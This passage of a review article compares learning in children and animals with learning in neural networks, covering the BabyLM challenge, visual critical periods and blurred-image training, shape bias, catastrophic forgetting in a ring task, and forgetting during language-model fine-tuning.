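Methods that imitate childhood have had mixed results. Curriculum learning, which gives a model easy text before hard text, was among the less effective approaches in 2023. But The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, written by a participant in the 2024 round, reports that ideas from human language learning can help and that recombining data can partly make up for having less of it. *BabyBabelLM* describes an experiment with German in which complex constructions helped models learn syntax, while fragments helped them learn words.

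The gap in data efficiency between people and machines has not closed, and closing it is still the stated aim in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The third round kept a track for text with images alongside the text-only one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced another round that extends the competition beyond English, which could show whether the results hold in other languages.

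*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (September 2026) doubts that any of this is yet a realistic model of a child. It finds no agreement on what counts as realistic text and says that training often rests on oversimplified ideas of how children learn. Researchers also dispute whether the tests measure real knowledge of syntax. These are fair objections to treating a BabyLM as a model of a child, but they do less to weaken the narrower finding about how much a learner can extract from 100 million words.

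### What the recordings leave out

A head camera records the results of a child's choices, such as the back of a toy the child has turned over. A network trained on the video cannot make such choices, so if it has trouble with the backs of toys, it cannot turn over more of them. Pandey and colleagues report the same limitation in their chick study, where the networks received images passively while real animals produced their own.

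Action also provides objectives that prediction does not. Hasson and colleagues give the examples of keeping one's balance while crossing a room and bringing food to the mouth. In each case the child finds out at once whether the attempt worked. Learning one skill then helps the child learn another, as standing leads to walking and walking to running. A child's goals also determine which parts of a scene are worth learning about, whereas a pixel loss gives a patch of wallpaper the same weight as an equally large patch of a face.

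Other people respond to what a child does. A parent may name the thing the child is pointing at, or give the wrong toy and try again when the child protests. A recording gives a network the parent's words but no response to its mistakes. Some researchers have begun to add such responses. *BabyBabelLM* describes an experiment in which an English-trained model learned Italian, helped by a reward from a "parent" model that had already learned it.

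Pandey and colleagues suggest linking the virtual camera to a real chick's head movements, so that a network would receive the images the chick saw. Their visual experience would then be almost identical, but the chick would still make all the choices. To study those choices, Pandey and colleagues have also released virtual chambers in which a network controls a simulated body and gathers its own images.

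## Poor early vision in animals and in networks

The timing of an animal's visual experience can matter as much as its content. The chicks in the white chamber imprinted on an object because they saw it soon after hatching. Biologists use the term "critical period" for an early phase like this, when experience has effects that later experience cannot fully undo.

In the 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut and later reopened it. Cells in the visual cortex had largely stopped responding to that eye and responded more to the other one, and the kitten's sight through that eye remained poor. In people, a cataract or a squint in infancy can have the same effect, known as amblyopia. According to *Autism*, a review of critical periods, similar disturbances in adulthood do much less harm or none.

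Closing both eyes affected kittens less than closing one, so a lack of visual input cannot be the whole explanation. The inputs from the two eyes compete for the same cells. In 1972, Guillery closed one eye and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. The closed eye kept its influence only in the part of the visual field that corresponded to the damage.

### What opens and closes the period

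In mice, the critical period for the effects of closing one eye runs from about day 20 to day 32 after birth. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* reports that this period begins only once the cells that inhibit their neighbours have matured. Artificially strengthening inhibition makes it begin earlier. Mice that lack an enzyme for making GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, do not respond to having an eye closed, but *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that benzodiazepines, drugs that boost the effect of GABA, restored their plasticity.

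Other molecules act as brakes that end the critical period. The best known of these molecules form perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that surrounds certain inhibitory cells. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several more, including a receptor for signals from the insulation around nerve fibres. Removing these brakes in adult animals, for example by dissolving the nets with an enzyme, makes the cortex once again sensitive to the closing of an eye.

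These interventions change the animal's plasticity but not what it has seen, so they are strong evidence that biological controls help set the period's timing. Experience also affects the timing, since raising animals in the dark can make the period last longer.

### Blurred images at the start of training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found something like a critical period in artificial networks, even though these networks have no inhibitory cells to mature and no perineuronal nets to dissolve.

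They trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through all the training images), they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore saw as many sharp images as a control network that had never seen blurred ones.

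Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended up much worse than the control, with up to three times its error rate. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late in training. In kittens that lose the use of one eye for 10 to 12 days, the harm varies with age in a similar way.

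Some early disturbances had no lasting effect. Networks that first trained on upside-down images or learned the wrong names for the categories soon caught up. An upside-down photograph still contains fine edges and textures, so the network can keep most of what it has learned about them. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Blur is worse because the network wrongly learns that photographs have no fine detail, rather than learning nothing about them.

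The step size shrank by 3% per epoch, which may explain part of the critical period but not all of it, because networks trained with a constant step size also had one, though it was longer. After 100 epochs of shrinking, the step size was about a twentieth of its starting value, so a network that saw its first sharp image then would have learned from it very slowly, as if a biological brake were limiting its plasticity. Networks with other architectures also had a critical period, and the harm increased with the number of layers.

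Achille and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training can undo the damage, but they tested 160 further epochs, which shows only that recovery is at best very slow. Every network had the same objective, learning rule, architecture and later images, so early experience alone made the difference. This counts against Karpathy's view that the objective determines the final result of learning.

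The comparison with kittens is less close than the similar curves make it look. The kittens had one eye closed, so their other eye could gain an advantage. Blurring the network's input could not have this effect because the network had only one "eye". Achille and colleagues used the kitten data because there was too little data on cataracts to draw a comparable curve.

### The rise and fall of Fisher information

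To find out what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which is the sensitivity of its outputs to its weights. For a single weight,

shift in output probabilities ∝ F × (change in weight)²

where F is the Fisher information. If F is close to zero, the weight can change with almost no effect on the output, as if the connection were hardly there.

For example, suppose a unit has one weight and an input of 1, and answers "yes" with probability p, calculated with the S-shaped logistic curve. The unit's Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when it is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" (p = 0.5) to about 0.01 when p reaches 0.99.

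In the full network, the total over all the weights rose steeply at first, then fell as accuracy levelled off, though accuracy was still improving slightly. The harm done by 40 epochs of blur rose and fell in much the same way. Achille and colleagues compare this with the monkey visual cortex, where the number of synapses climbs early in life and then declines.

They also used Fisher information to measure which layers the network relied on. With sharp images, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, most of it was in the higher layers, and it largely stayed there when the images became sharp. If the blur ended sooner, some of it moved back to the middle layers. Upside-down images did not change the distribution.

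The layer measurements are more informative than the match between the two curves, because they show a difference that persists after the blur is removed. The match is only a correlation. Fisher information also falls when a network's outputs become more confident, as it does in the single unit, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the network has become harder to change.

### Competition without a clock

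Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. They used deep linear networks, in which each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so units cannot get stuck at zero. They also kept the step size constant, so no preset schedule could produce the critical period.

Their first model has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Suppose the input is 1 and the outputs should add up to 1. Briefly blocking one pathway gives the other a head start, so when the block ends, the pathway that stayed open contributes 0.2 and the blocked one 0.1. The table shows the contributions that gradient descent then reaches, if the steps are small and the weights within each pathway are equal.

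| Weights in a row in each pathway | Final share of open pathway | Final share of blocked pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With one weight each, both pathways grow by the same amount. With several weights in a row, the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weights in its pathway, so the stronger pathway grows faster. If the block lasts until the open pathway contributes the whole 1, no error remains, and the blocked pathway learns nothing however long training continues. A block that starts after both pathways have learned their share changes nothing.

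Kleinman and colleagues found this pattern in a network with four layers per pathway. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned everything. Blocking it for the same length of time late in training had almost no effect. They also repeated Guillery's experiment by permanently removing one feature from the open pathway, and the blocked pathway then learned only that feature.

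This models competition between the eyes well, but not poor vision overall, because the network as a whole always learned the right outputs. To model poor vision overall, Kleinman and colleagues used a second task, in which a network fills in the gaps in a 100 by 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. They first trained it on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. The longer it had trained on the first table, the worse it filled in the second. Starting with a simpler table did no harm, and neither did starting with the more complex one if the network was given 3,000 or more entries.

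A single-layer network was unaffected, but its error was already 0.795 without the first table, compared with 0.0001 for three layers, which left little room for it to get worse. The starting weights matter when few entries are known, because many tables fit those entries, as in the two-weight network. Once enough entries are known, only one table fits.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the competition between pathways from loss of plasticity, which can affect a whole network. In that competition, the blocked pathway could still learn but had no error to learn from.

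### When blurred vision helps

Every healthy infant starts life with blurred vision, and *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang et al., 2018) proposes that this may even be useful. Children treated late for cataracts they were born with often have lasting trouble perceiving how the features of a face are arranged. The standard explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces, but the paper suggests instead that their vision was too sharp when they began to see. A newborn cannot make out small details, so it has to combine information from large areas of an image, which is useful for recognising faces.

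They tested this idea on networks that learned to recognise faces. Training on blurred images and then sharp ones gave the best results across a range of blur levels, and produced units that responded to larger areas of the image.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and got the same results, but they also trained a network on a mix of blurred and sharp images throughout. It did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. When they gave two networks the same 500 epochs of mixed training, the one first trained for 250 extra epochs on blurred images did worse. This is strong evidence that the original advantage came from seeing both kinds of image rather than from seeing the blurred ones first.

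The experiments are also more consistent with Achille and colleagues' findings than they might seem. The network trained on blurred images first did worse on sharp images than one trained only on sharp images. It did better only when the test included blurred images.

The type of image also matters. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* (2021), Jang and Tong found that networks trained on blurred and then sharp faces could still cope with blur after training, but networks trained the same way on objects could not.

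Evidence from children is suggestive. *Face specific identification impairments* (2024) followed children and young adults in India who had surgery for cataracts years after birth. Those who had seen almost nothing before surgery got better at recognising flowers and bicycles but not faces, while those whose sight had been at least as good as a newborn's improved at all three. But the groups were small, and the full comparison between them was not statistically significant. The second group also had more visual experience of every kind, so a critical period for faces would explain the result equally well.

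### A simulated infancy

More recent work copies infant vision more closely. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to age 25. They altered the training images to match, so that a network began training with a newborn's view and ended with an adult's.

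Contrast was the hardest part to imitate. An image can be broken down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with its own strength. At every simulated age t, the program deleted patterns weaker than

threshold = strongest pattern × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where C is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its adult value, β sets the threshold at birth, and λ affects how fast the threshold falls. With β at 0.0001, one of the values they tried, a "newborn" network loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. By adulthood, C is 1 and nothing is lost.

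The main test used images with conflicting shape and texture, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape rather than texture, and it is about 0.96 in adults and usually between 0.2 and 0.4 in networks. A network trained normally on 1.5 million photographs scored 0.34 and named 63.0% of ordinary test images correctly. One version of the simulated infancy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range, but made the network less accurate.

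Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some parts of the simulated development:

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal images) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each score comes from a single training run, but the gap between contrast and the rest is large. The patterns above the contrast threshold mostly trace the outlines of objects, while the weaker ones carry much of the texture. Earlier studies that only blurred their images may therefore have left out the most important part of infant vision.

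A network with a high shape bias may still fail to recognise whole shapes. Networks trained on photographs repainted in other styles also score well on the conflict test, but one of them recognised only 14.3% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes. The best network with a simulated infancy recognised 36.2%, and a normally trained network recognised 8.7%.

The order of the alterations also mattered. When Lu and colleagues gave a network the same alterations in random order, it relied less on shape than the network that had them in order of age. This is consistent with Katzhendler and Weinshall's results, because they measured accuracy and altered only sharpness. Lu and colleagues kept the architecture and the task the same, and found similar effects with two self-supervised objectives and eight other architectures. A network's preference for texture therefore depends at least partly on how its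 images change during training, even when its objective stays the same.

The simulated infancy left out the decline in plasticity that occurs in real infancy. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, imitated this decline by reducing the step size halfway through training, just as the images changed from blurred to sharp. This helped networks keep what they had learned from the blurred images, but by at most 6 percentage points. Starting with blurred images made more difference than reducing the step size.

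### Damage and development

Achille and colleagues blurred every image by the same amount until they restored all the fine detail at once. They then tested their networks on sharp images to find out what a network can no longer learn after a long deprivation. Lu and colleagues restored detail gradually and tested their networks on conflicting cues and damaged images to find out which features the networks would come to prefer. Some of these networks relied more on shape even though they lost some accuracy on sharp photographs.

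The length of the blur also differs. Infants' vision becomes nearly as sharp as an adult's within a few years, according to *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. Most of its tests used a simulated infancy in which each epoch stood for two months, so the first three years took up only 18 of 150 epochs. Contrast sensitivity took longer to mature, but most of the blur was gone early in training. Networks in the cataract experiment also recovered when the blur ended early. Epochs in the two studies are not equivalent, but a short period of poor vision could guide learning, while a longer one could damage it.

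### Whether the causes are the same

The networks show that a critical period does not require a biological clock. But any system that learns fast at first and slowly later is likely to be most sensitive at the start, so similar sensitivity curves in animals and networks are weak evidence of a shared cause. In animals there is also direct evidence for a clock. When an enzyme dissolves an adult animal's perineuronal nets, the animal becomes sensitive again to having an eye closed. Early learning alone cannot explain this, because the animal's past experience has not changed.

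Learning itself could still be part of the explanation for critical periods in animals. Achille and colleagues suggest that the loss of physical plasticity in brains might result from how learning has distributed information, rather than cause the critical period. The effect of raising animals in the dark fits this idea, since animals that have seen nothing have less to consolidate. Both processes most likely operate in animals, and animals resemble networks most closely in the competition between the eyes.

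An experiment on adult animals that had one eye closed when young could test whether the main obstacle to recovery is early learning or the brakes on plasticity. Researchers would dissolve the perineuronal nets in half of the animals, then cover the good eye in half of each group. In Kleinman and colleagues' network, the blocked pathway learns nothing because the open one leaves no error to correct. Covering the open pathway would bring the error back, and the blocked pathway would start to learn, though slowly at first because its weights are still small. If early learning is the main obstacle in animals, covering the good eye should restore sight in the weak one even with the nets in place, and dissolving the nets alone should do little. If the brakes are the main obstacle, covering the good eye should do little until the nets are gone.

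## Learning one task after another in people and networks

Early experience can limit what a brain or a network learns later. New learning can also damage earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Comparisons of forgetting in people and networks have usually involved different things learned in different ways. People often use such comparisons to describe catastrophic forgetting as a weakness of networks that humans don't share, pointing out that someone who learns to drive does not forget how to ride a bicycle. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same tasks in the same order.

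### Plants on a ring

Each participant learned where six imaginary plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. Within a task, a single rule set the angle from every plant's summer place to its winter place. If rule A is 120 degrees clockwise, a plant at 40 degrees in summer belongs at 160 degrees in winter. Participants marked the summer place, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. They had to memorise the summer places one by one, but they could work out the winter places from the rule. For one plant they never saw the correct winter place, so they had to rely on the rule.

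After 120 trials, six new plants appeared unannounced for another 120 trials. For one group, the rule stayed at 120 degrees. For a second group it shifted by 30 degrees, to 90 or 150, and for a third by 180 degrees, to 300. Then the first six plants came back. Participants still saw the correct summer places but not the winter ones, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using. If rule B was 90 degrees, someone who had overwritten rule A would now put the plant with a summer place of 40 degrees at 130 in winter instead of 160.

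Holton and colleagues analysed data from 305 people, who each took part online for about 35 minutes. For each person, they also trained a network on the same sequence of plants. The networks were linear and had two layers of weights. Each plant had its own input unit, and the outputs were the coordinates of its summer and winter places.

The researchers scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − error in degrees / 180

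If a learner applies rule A perfectly to the new plants, its accuracy stays the same when rule B is identical to rule A, falls by 0.17 (30/180) when rule B is shifted by 30 degrees, and falls to zero when it is shifted by 180 degrees. When the new plants appeared, the networks' accuracy fell by 0.17 in the 30-degree group and almost to zero in the 180-degree group, as if they were still applying rule A. When the first plants came back, the 30-degree networks applied rule B to them, while the 180-degree networks returned to rule A.

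Similar rules therefore helped the networks learn the new task but harmed their performance on the old one, and people showed the same two effects more weakly. People in the 180-degree group had the largest drop in accuracy on the new plants, although their answers were widely scattered and did not stick to the old rule. At the retest, people in the 30-degree group used rule B more often than those in the 180-degree group. Both results held in a second sample. The scoring partly explains the difference in accuracy, because an answer based on the old rule scores higher when the new rule is close to it. It does not explain the retest result, which is based on estimates of how often each person used each rule.

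### Why similar rules collide

Holton and colleagues examined the hidden layer to see why the networks forgot one rule and kept the other. After task A, the layer's activity for the six plants lay in a plane, so two numbers were enough to describe its activity for each plant. After task B, they measured the angle between this plane and the one for the new plants. The angle was 0 degrees when the rule had stayed the same or shifted by 30 degrees, so both tasks shared a plane. It was 90 degrees when the rule had shifted by 180 degrees, so the new task had a separate plane.

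The coordinates show why. Take a plant whose summer place is at 0 degrees. The network has to output four numbers for it, two for summer and two for winter:

- rule of 120 degrees: (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87)
- rule of 90 degrees: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- rule of 300 degrees: (1, 0, 0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two of these lists is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The first list has an overlap of 2 with itself, 1.87 with the second list and 0 with the third. A network that has learned the 120-degree rule can therefore reuse its old plane for the 90-degree rule and only has to adjust the weights from the plane to the outputs. But the old plants depend on the same weights, so adjusting them also moves those plants' winter places.

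The old plane doesn't help the network learn the 300-degree rule, because the correct summer place pulls a new plant one way within that plane and the correct winter place pulls it back by the same amount. The network makes little progress until it has built a new plane, and its loss does stay flat for a while before it falls. Building a new plane is slow, but it leaves the old one intact.

Different rules protect old learning only if the tasks also have different inputs. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort blobs by horizontal position and then by vertical position. The same blobs appeared in both tasks, and an extra input signalled which task applied. After the second task, the network sorted the blobs by vertical position whatever the signal. The signal had been unnecessary while the network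 was learning one task at a time. When the researchers mixed the two tasks from the start, the network learned both perfectly.

In an earlier experiment with the same structure, people chose which trees to plant in two gardens. Leaves mattered in one garden and branches in the other. Unlike the network, people did better after learning the gardens one at a time than after learning them mixed together. Flesch and colleagues reproduced this pattern by making two changes to the network. They let the task signal carry over from one trial to the next, which caused confusion when tasks alternated, and they added a Hebbian step that strengthened the connections between each task signal and the units useful for that task. Brains might separate tasks in this way, but the model shows only that this method would work.

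When people alternate between tasks, similarity can also hinder learning from the start. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people learned two alternating tasks about whether a seed would grow. Those whose tasks had the same hidden structure got 60.4% right during training, compared with 66.6% for those whose tasks had different structures. The researchers had expected the reverse. In the same-structure group, brain recordings showed related activity for the two tasks, and this activity became more distinct with practice as the accuracy gap between the groups narrowed. Holton and colleagues had no brain recordings, so these results add independent evidence that people also have to separate similar tasks.

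### The people who overwrote the rule

The average for the 30-degree group hides two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 47.5% answered the retest mostly with rule B, and the rest went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call them lumpers and splitters. (They had left out another 21 people who never learned rule B, so the lumpers were about 38% of the whole group.)

| | Lumpers, who overwrote rule A | Splitters, who kept it |
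|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the new plants appeared | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on the memorised summer places | 0.600 | 0.671 |
| Correct about which half of the study a plant first appeared in | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. On the plant without winter feedback, the lumpers were wrong by about 34 degrees on average and the splitters by about 56. The lumpers were better at applying the rule to something new, but worse at remembering individual plants. A difference in effort would not explain this, because each group did better on some measures. The splitters seem to have relied more on memorised places, which do not update when the rule changes.

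Networks also split into these two types when the researchers changed the size of their starting weights. With small starting weights, a network organizes its hidden layer around the rule during training. With large ones, each plant produces its own random pattern in the hidden layer even before training, and the network mostly learns to read the right answer from that pattern. In the 30-degree group, networks with small starting weights used rule B throughout the retest, while those with large ones used it only 20% of the time. But on the plant without winter feedback, the networks with large starting weights scored 0.59, compared with 0.94 for those with small ones. The objective, the learning rule and the data were the same, so the starting weights determined whether the network forgot.

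Almost half of the people in the 30-degree group who learned rule B overwrote rule A, and some networks largely kept rule A, so it is wrong to say that networks forget and people do not, at least for this task. People and networks may still forget for different reasons. Nothing in a brain corresponds directly to the size of a network's starting weights, and nobody has tested whether lumpers on this task are also lumpers on others.

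The experiment also provides little evidence about how people keep skills for decades. Everyone learned both tasks in a single short session, with six plants in each, so sleep could not strengthen the first rule before they learned the second. The networks were about as simple as possible. The researchers found the same behaviour when they added a simple non-linear function, but a large modern network might separate tasks differently.

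### Replay and protected weights

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid catastrophic forgetting by using two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences in patterns that overlap little. The cortex learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, especially during sleep, so that the cortex learns them gradually, interspersed with older ones.

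The two-weight network from the start of the report shows why mixing helps. It first learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0), then forgot this while learning to output −2 for the input (1, 1). If training alternates between the two examples, later steps on the first example correct the errors caused by steps on the second. The weights eventually reach 2 and −4, which satisfy both tasks.

Engineers use replay too, mixing some stored old examples with the new ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the effect in a toy model that can combine an old behaviour with a new one. Training the model to imitate only new examples reduces the old behaviour's share to zero, even though the model could have kept it. If a fifth of the examples are old, the old behaviour's share settles at exactly a fifth, though the match is less exact in real networks.

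Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, stores information about the weights instead of old examples. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017, partly inspired by evidence that brains make some synapses less plastic after learning. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (weight − old weight)²

F is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much the weight influences the network's outputs on the old task. The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty protects old learning. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task.

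In the two-weight network, the first task used only the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the second. With weights w₁ and w₂, the loss on the second task becomes

(w₁ + w₂ + 2)² + (λ/2) × (w₁ − 2)²

This is zero only when w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −4, so with any positive λ, gradient descent can reach the solution that satisfies both tasks.

The method works this well only because the second weight was free to change. If two tasks need different values for the same weight, the penalty can only produce a compromise. The method also has to save the old weights and their importance when a task ends, so a person or the system must detect when that happens. In the ring experiment, nobody told the participants that the task had changed. Protecting more weights also makes new tasks harder to learn, though this is different from the general decline in learning ability that long training can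 cause. Prospective configuration, the learning rule from the example of the bear, reduces interference within each update but keeps no record of earlier tasks.

Holton and colleagues simulated both replay and elastic weight consolidation, but neither reproduced the behaviour of the splitters, who avoided forgetting but generalised poorly. Networks with large starting weights still matched the splitters best. The researchers suggest that the brain's versions of these protections may need more time than the session allowed. Experimenters could test this by teaching people rule A one day and rule B the next. If replay during sleep protects rule A, fewer people should overwrite it than when they learn both rules on the same day.

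### Imitation and reward in language models

Companies normally keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it, so conversations don't make it forget. Forgetting becomes a problem when developers train the model further, for example to make it better at chemistry. They can train it to imitate written answers, using the next-token loss, or use reinforcement learning to reward the correct answers it generates.

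In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies with different settings, then compared copies that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's scores on unrelated tests, while imitation lowered them substantially, most of all after training on maths. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same difference.

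They explain this by how far training moves a model's answers away from those of the original model. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over questions from the new task:

distance = sum over answers of p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gives to an answer, and p is the probability after training. The distance is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows quickly when an answer that used to be likely becomes rare.

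They studied this in a small network that was given a picture of a handwritten digit and had to output any even digit if the pictured digit was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, "8" was also correct. The table uses invented probabilities for that picture.

| Answer | Original network | After reward | After imitating "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (correct) | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.01 |
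| "8" (correct) | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.98 |
| "7" (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance from original | 0 | 1.18 | 3.20 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the network already gives, so in the ideal case it raises the correct ones in proportion and leaves their ratio at five to one. Imitation moves the network towards whichever answer the examples contain, however unlikely that answer was before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the policy-gradient method ends at the always-correct solution closest to the original. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

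In the small network, the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, however the researchers trained the network. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Even when the researchers weighted these changes by Fisher information, roughly as elastic weight consolidation does, the changes accounted for only 58% of the variation in the small network.

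To separate the effect of the training method from that of the answers, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the small network least, then trained it to imitate them. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which amounts to having a model imitate its own correct answers, preserved old abilities about as well as the full version. The protection therefore comes from which of the many correct answers a model learns from, not from reward. A model's own answers help because they are usually close to what it already does.

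### Later tests of the distance explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models from two families, with up to 8 billion weights. They also attribute it to training on the model's own answers. Collecting new answers before each pass through the training questions was enough to produce the advantage, but collecting them only once, from the original model, was not. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning hardly affected how well several models followed instructions.

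Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with bell curves representing a model's behaviour. If the model has only one curve for both old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than imitation. If it has two, reinforcement learning moves the second curve to the new task and barely changes the first, while imitation also shifts part of the first. As in the ring experiment, a learner forgets less if it can store new knowledge separately.

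Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that imitation has to forget more than reinforcement learning. They trained a model of about 7 billion weights to use tools. Compared with the setting that scored best on the new task, smaller steps with fewer examples per step lowered the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's old performance. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen imitation forget the most, and found that with better settings, imitation matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had reported that smaller steps made imitation fall short on the new task, even with more training.

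Imitation thus seems to cause less forgetting than the first studies suggested, but the dispute is not settled. Shenfeld and colleagues had already varied their settings widely, and Joshi and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning in only one case. Joshi and colleagues' result is also compatible with the distance explanation, since smaller steps may keep a model closer to where it started. It is clearer evidence against the idea that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting.

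Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss was on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a maths problem, while its scores on multiple-choice tests changed much less. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but be worse at using it in its answers.

Other work suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models whose answers moved almost exactly the same distance, but one kept 83% of its old performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small and measured distance differently, so it does not refute the original finding. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that distance does not fully predict forgetting. In its tests on a single model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits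 behind old abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to words in the training answers that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving those words out of the loss almost eliminated the forgetting. This may be much the same explanation on a smaller scale, because overturning a confident prediction adds a lot to the distance.

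If so, imitation should do less harm when the examples come from a similar model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers written by a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from another company. The Gemma model forgot much more. On one difficult science test outside its training, the smaller Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. How much a model forgets therefore depends both on the objective and on how well the training answers fit what the model has already learned.

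### Learning without changing weights

A language model with fixed weights can still learn from its input text. Given "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:", it can follow the pattern and name the plum's colour. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change the model's activity but not its weights, so they don't overwrite what it learned earlier. But the model can use what it learned from the examples only while they remain in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once.

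Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, compare this with how people sometimes infer a rule from a few examples and sometimes learn slowly by trial and error. In an earlier experiment, people learned to place coloured animals on a grid. The colour gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other. Someone who knows that blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People saw nine of the 25 combinations. When the examples came in blocks, such as all the blue animals together, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random.

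By contrast, a network that learned only by changing its weights did worse with blocks, because learning each block overwrote what it had learned from the one before. It could not place new combinations in either case. Russin and colleagues then gave a network practice on many similar tasks until it could solve new ones in context. This network could place new combinations, and it did better with blocks. When the researchers rotated the task so that no simple rule fitted, in-context learning failed, and the network went back to learning by changing its weights and forgot earlier blocks.

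One network could behave like both kinds of human learner because the two kinds of learning interact. Weights change in response to errors, and a network that solves a task from its context makes few errors. It adapts quickly, but its weights hardly change, so it retains little. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who remember less later when they can solve a task by holding the information in mind. The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why blocks help people, because the researchers had trained the network on blocked examples, and that training could be why it learned better from blocks.

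In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) tested the two kinds of learning more directly. Participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of pictures and numbers and had to choose the number that matched it. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the picture's copy in the ring, so people could either find this rule or memorise the number for each picture.

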